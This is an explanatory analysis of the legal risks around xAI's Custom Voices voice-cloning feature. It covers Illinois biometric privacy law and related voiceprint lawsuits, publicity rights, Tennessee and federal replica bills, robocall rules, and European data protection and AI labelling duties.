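In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that every scan of an employee's fingerprint was a separate violation, which let these sums multiply quickly. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Legislators changed the rule in August 2024, so a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, with at most one recovery. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to cases already pending when it passed, according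 to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

Suppose 10,000 people in Illinois each made three custom voices, and xAI collected two voiceprints per voice without the required notices. The numbers of people and voices are invented:

| How a court counts | Negligent | Reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Every collection separately (the old rule) | $60 million | $300 million |
| Once per person | $10 million | $50 million |
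| Once per person for each of five duties in the Act | $50 million | $250 million |

The last row uses a legal theory from lawsuits filed in May 2026, in which the plaintiffs seek a separate payment for each section of the Act that a company violated.

Even the smallest of these totals is large for a feature that costs nothing to set up. At $15 per million characters, xAI takes in $1,000 only after selling a customer about 67 million characters of speech, enough to read more than 130 novels aloud.

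### How a safety check can create a legal duty

xAI measures voices in order to protect people from impostors. But an embedding that can show whether two clips come from one speaker could probably also help to identify that speaker, if xAI had a named recording to compare it with.

A recent ruling suggests that BIPA may apply to a company that could identify people from their voiceprints, even if it never does. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman accuses Meta of collecting her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had never used her recordings to identify her. In June 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case, writing that "BIPA applies if it could". Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that she also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment. Meta may still win, since the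 judge decided only that the evidence justified a trial.

xAI would have some good arguments of its own. Its check compares two clips and doesn't establish who the speaker is. xAI might also discard the embeddings within seconds, though that would help it more with the rules on retention than with those on notice, because the Act covers obtaining a voiceprint as well as keeping one.

A service that only asks customers to tick a box avoids this risk but does far less to stop impostors. BIPA allows the better check, and xAI could comply by showing the speaker a notice, collecting a signature and publishing a retention schedule. It may have decided that serving Illinois customers wasn't worth the remaining risk.

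Dropping the similarity check wouldn't necessarily make Custom Voices safe to offer in Illinois, because the cloning model might also make a voiceprint. ZONOS3-Mini arguably does this when it works from a speaker embedding.

### Why BIPA is the likely reason

Texas also has a biometric law that names voiceprints, and Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under it, according to Loevy + Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026). Yet xAI offers Custom Voices in Texas. The two states probably differ in xAI's treatment because only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, while any affected speaker can sue under Illinois's BIPA. Biometric Update's *Have you heard voiceprint biometric suits are on the rise* described BIPA in 2023 as the only biometric law that lets individuals sue. Washington has since allowed private suits under a health privacy law that covers biometric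 data, but that law doesn't provide BIPA's fixed payments.

Other companies have withdrawn features from Illinois. MLex reports that plaintiffs in another case say Meta switched off Messenger's augmented reality filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022. Google's AI Studio blocks voice cloning in both states.

Blocking Illinois customers may also make it harder to sue xAI there. Loevy + Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against ElevenLabs argues that an Illinois court has authority over the company partly because it could have blocked users in the state and chose not to. The plaintiffs filed the complaint on 11 May, after xAI had excluded Illinois, so it can't have prompted xAI's decision.

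It is unclear whether xAI enforces the Illinois exclusion by checking the customer's address or the speaker's location, and the two can differ. A game studio in Ohio with an Enterprise contract might upload a recording that an actor made in Chicago. The actor could then argue that xAI had obtained an Illinois resident's voiceprint, even though no customer in Illinois had used the product.

xAI also still faces BIPA claims over its other products. In October an Illinois resident sued the company for allegedly collecting and keeping faceprints without written consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). The proposed class action concerns people who upload photos of their faces for Grok to edit, as Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* reports.

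### The Alexa case

The closest precedent for deliberately recorded voices is a class action over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa's Voice ID feature learns to recognise each member of a household. Users agree to terms in the app and then read several phrases aloud. Of the three plaintiffs, one had read ten phrases and the others four each, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

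Amazon's screen asked users to "authorize the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID". The plaintiffs say this wasn't enough, because none of the prompts mentioned a voiceprint or biometric data. Amazon says there is no evidence that Voice ID creates voiceprints, and that users consented in writing anyway.

On 19 November 2025 Judge Franklin Valderrama allowed the case to go ahead as a class action. He found that whether Amazon had made voiceprints, and whether it had obtained valid consent, could each have the same answer for all the users because they had gone through the same enrolment. He didn't decide either question. Amazon had admitted that about 1.18 million users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled. One recovery per person would total about $1.18 billion at $1,000 each, or $5.9 billion at $5,000.

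The judge did remove one of the three plaintiffs as a class representative because the plaintiff had enrolled in 2022, three years after the suit began, and should have known by then what he was agreeing to. Amazon argued that BIPA doesn't protect people who were outside Illinois when they enrolled, but Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that the court accepted evidence that Amazon's own records could show where users were.

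xAI's process resembles Amazon's, since both ask a willing person to read aloud so that software can analyse the voice. Amazon keeps the result to recognise the user later, while xAI may need its embeddings only once. If the court decides that Amazon's wording was too vague, though, a company that asks for a passphrase without mentioning voiceprints would have reason to worry.

Voiceprint cases can also end in small settlements or in defeat for the plaintiffs. In 2023 Whole Foods, an Amazon subsidiary, paid $300,000 (about $900 per worker before legal fees) to settle claims by 330 warehouse workers whose voices it had used to verify their identities. In May 2026 another appeals court upheld a victory for Amazon and the voice security company Pindrop over their processing of an insurer's customer calls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Biometric Suit Over John Hancock Customer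 Calls* (2026).

### Nine lawsuits over training

Between 11 and 13 May 2026, Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine proposed class actions in Chicago. They sued Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, but not xAI. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcaster, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) describes the suits as a new use of a law that has mostly produced cases about fingerprint timeclocks.

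The plaintiffs say that the companies trained voice models on their public recordings without asking, and so collected their voiceprints. They argue that training teaches a model what distinguishes one speaker from another and stores it in the model's parameters. They want damages, and they want the companies to destroy the models or retrain them without the recordings, which would be a far heavier penalty than deleting a database entry.

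This theory is difficult to prove. The companies haven't published lists of the recordings they used, so the plaintiffs have to infer that theirs were among them. They point out that their recordings are long, clear and easy to find online, which makes them useful for training, but many other recordings are too. A court would also have to decide whether a general model trained on thousands of people's voices contains a voiceprint of any one of them.

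In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the cases against them. Both companies say the plaintiffs have offered no facts showing that anyone used their voices, Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors’ AI training suits*. Google also says that it trains on licensed YouTube content, and that nobody has properly alleged that it extracts voiceprints or produces a voice the public would recognise. According to Yelovets in *When a voice becomes data*, the claims were still unproven on 20 October. The judges do not appear to have ruled on either request.

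These suits differ from a possible case about Custom Voices because the plaintiffs never took part in making a clone. xAI's customers know they are recording their voices, and xAI could ask them for a release on the same screen. A company that trains on millions of hours of audio can't easily ask everyone recorded for a release. But the plaintiffs also claim that ElevenLabs processes voices the same way when it trains its models as when it clones a customer's voice. If a court agrees, the argument could extend to other companies' cloning services.

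### Rights over the use of a voice

BIPA regulates how a company collects and handles voiceprints. Other laws govern the use of a cloned voice, and they mostly apply to the person or business using it.

Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity and can cover imitations. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue over a car advertisement that used another singer to imitate her voice. An advertiser that used a clone of her voice would face a similar claim. The rules vary by state, but most concern advertising and trade, so they offer little help to a parent who receives a fake call in a son's voice. Prosecutors would have to charge the caller with fraud or identity theft.

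The right of publicity would matter to Clara if the shop used her clone in advertisements she had never agreed to. Her claim would be mainly against the shop, which chose the words and benefited from them. In California, a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica can also be unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. This rule affects a studio that clones an actor's voice more than it affects xAI.

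AI companies can also be liable when they sell the voices themselves. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors continue with claims under state law against Lovo, which they accuse of selling clones of their voices without permission. He dismissed most of their federal claims. A Massachusetts case against the music service Suno has also survived so far, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). The musicians in that case object to users typing in an artist's name to get songs that evoke the artist.

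#### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is more explicit about AI. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and covers simulations as well as recordings. It applies to people who knowingly publish or distribute someone's voice without permission, and to companies that supply a tool whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation.

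xAI would have a strong defence to a claim about its tool. It designed Custom Voices for speakers who take part, and the passphrase check is evidence of that purpose even if some impostors get through. A website that advertised unauthorised celebrity voices would have a much weaker case. So the check could increase xAI's legal risk in Illinois and reduce it in Tennessee.

#### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has considered a similar right nationwide. The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would let people decide who may make a realistic digital replica of their voice or appearance. Those who make or publish replicas without permission would be liable, and online platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. A company like xAI would be liable for its product mainly if it had designed or marketed it for making unauthorised replicas.

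The bill would also limit a living adult's voice licence to ten years and require it to be in writing and describe the intended uses. That would give Clara more protection than a passphrase does. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Phone calls

Less than three weeks after the Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The ruling, issued on 8 February 2024, means that callers generally need consent from the people they ring before using such a voice, as they do for a recorded message.

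The rule applies to whoever makes the call, which would usually be xAI's customer or a scammer. xAI supplies the speech and normally wouldn't be liable unless it was closely involved in placing the calls. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

The rule applies even if the speaker agreed to the cloning. If the shop owner uses a clone of her own voice to call 2,000 people about a sale, and none of them has agreed to such calls, she could owe $500 for each, or $1 million in total. The rule doesn't apply when people call her shop and the same clone answers.

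The Supreme Court weakened the ruling slightly in June 2025, when it decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that judges in private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Judges could still reach the same result, since a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The larger problem is enforcement, because a caller who is already committing fraud won't ask for consent first.

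### What European law would ask

xAI hasn't explained why it limits Custom Voices to the United States. European law can't be the whole explanation, because the limit also excludes Canada, Japan and every other country. xAI may simply have wanted to start at home. But a European launch would bring two sets of duties, one for the data and one for the audio.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It binds companies outside the European Union that offer services to people there, so xAI couldn't avoid it by running the service from Texas. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone uniquely as especially sensitive, and forbids this use unless an exception applies. The obvious exception for voice cloning is explicit consent.

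xAI could argue that comparing two clips doesn't identify anyone. A regulator might answer that confirming a speaker's identity is enough, and xAI does tell users to read the passphrase "to confirm your identity". The customer would have duties too. In Clara's case, the shop would probably count as the "controller", which decides why and how to use the recording, and xAI as the "processor" that handles it on the shop's behalf. xAI might be a controller for its own security check.

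Consent under the GDPR must be as easy to withdraw as to give. If the shop relied on Clara's consent, she could withdraw it when she left, and the shop would normally have to stop using her voice. European regulators also doubt that employees can consent freely, since refusing might harm them at work. The shop might therefore need another legal basis for the recording, such as a contract, but it would still need explicit consent for a biometric check.

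#### Labels for synthetic speech

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between the provider that supplies a system and the business that uses it. Its transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026:

| Duty | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | The provider, here xAI |
| Mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it | The provider |
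| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | The business that uses the system |

Lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market more time to meet the second duty, apparently until 2 December 2026. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The Act's definition of a deepfake includes audio that resembles a real person and would falsely seem authentic, whether or not the person agreed to it. A company that used a clone to deliver its chief executive's keynote in French would therefore have to disclose this, even if the executive had read the passphrase and approved the speech. Novels, films and satire need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Someone who makes a clip for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label it under the Act, but other laws may still apply.

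xAI's restriction to the United States may not keep it entirely outside these rules. The AI Act also covers providers and businesses elsewhere when people use a system's output in the EU. An American publisher could make an audiobook with a custom voice and sell it in Germany. The publisher might then have to disclose that the narration is artificial, and xAI might have to mark the audio, even though neither had offered voice cloning to anyone in Europe.
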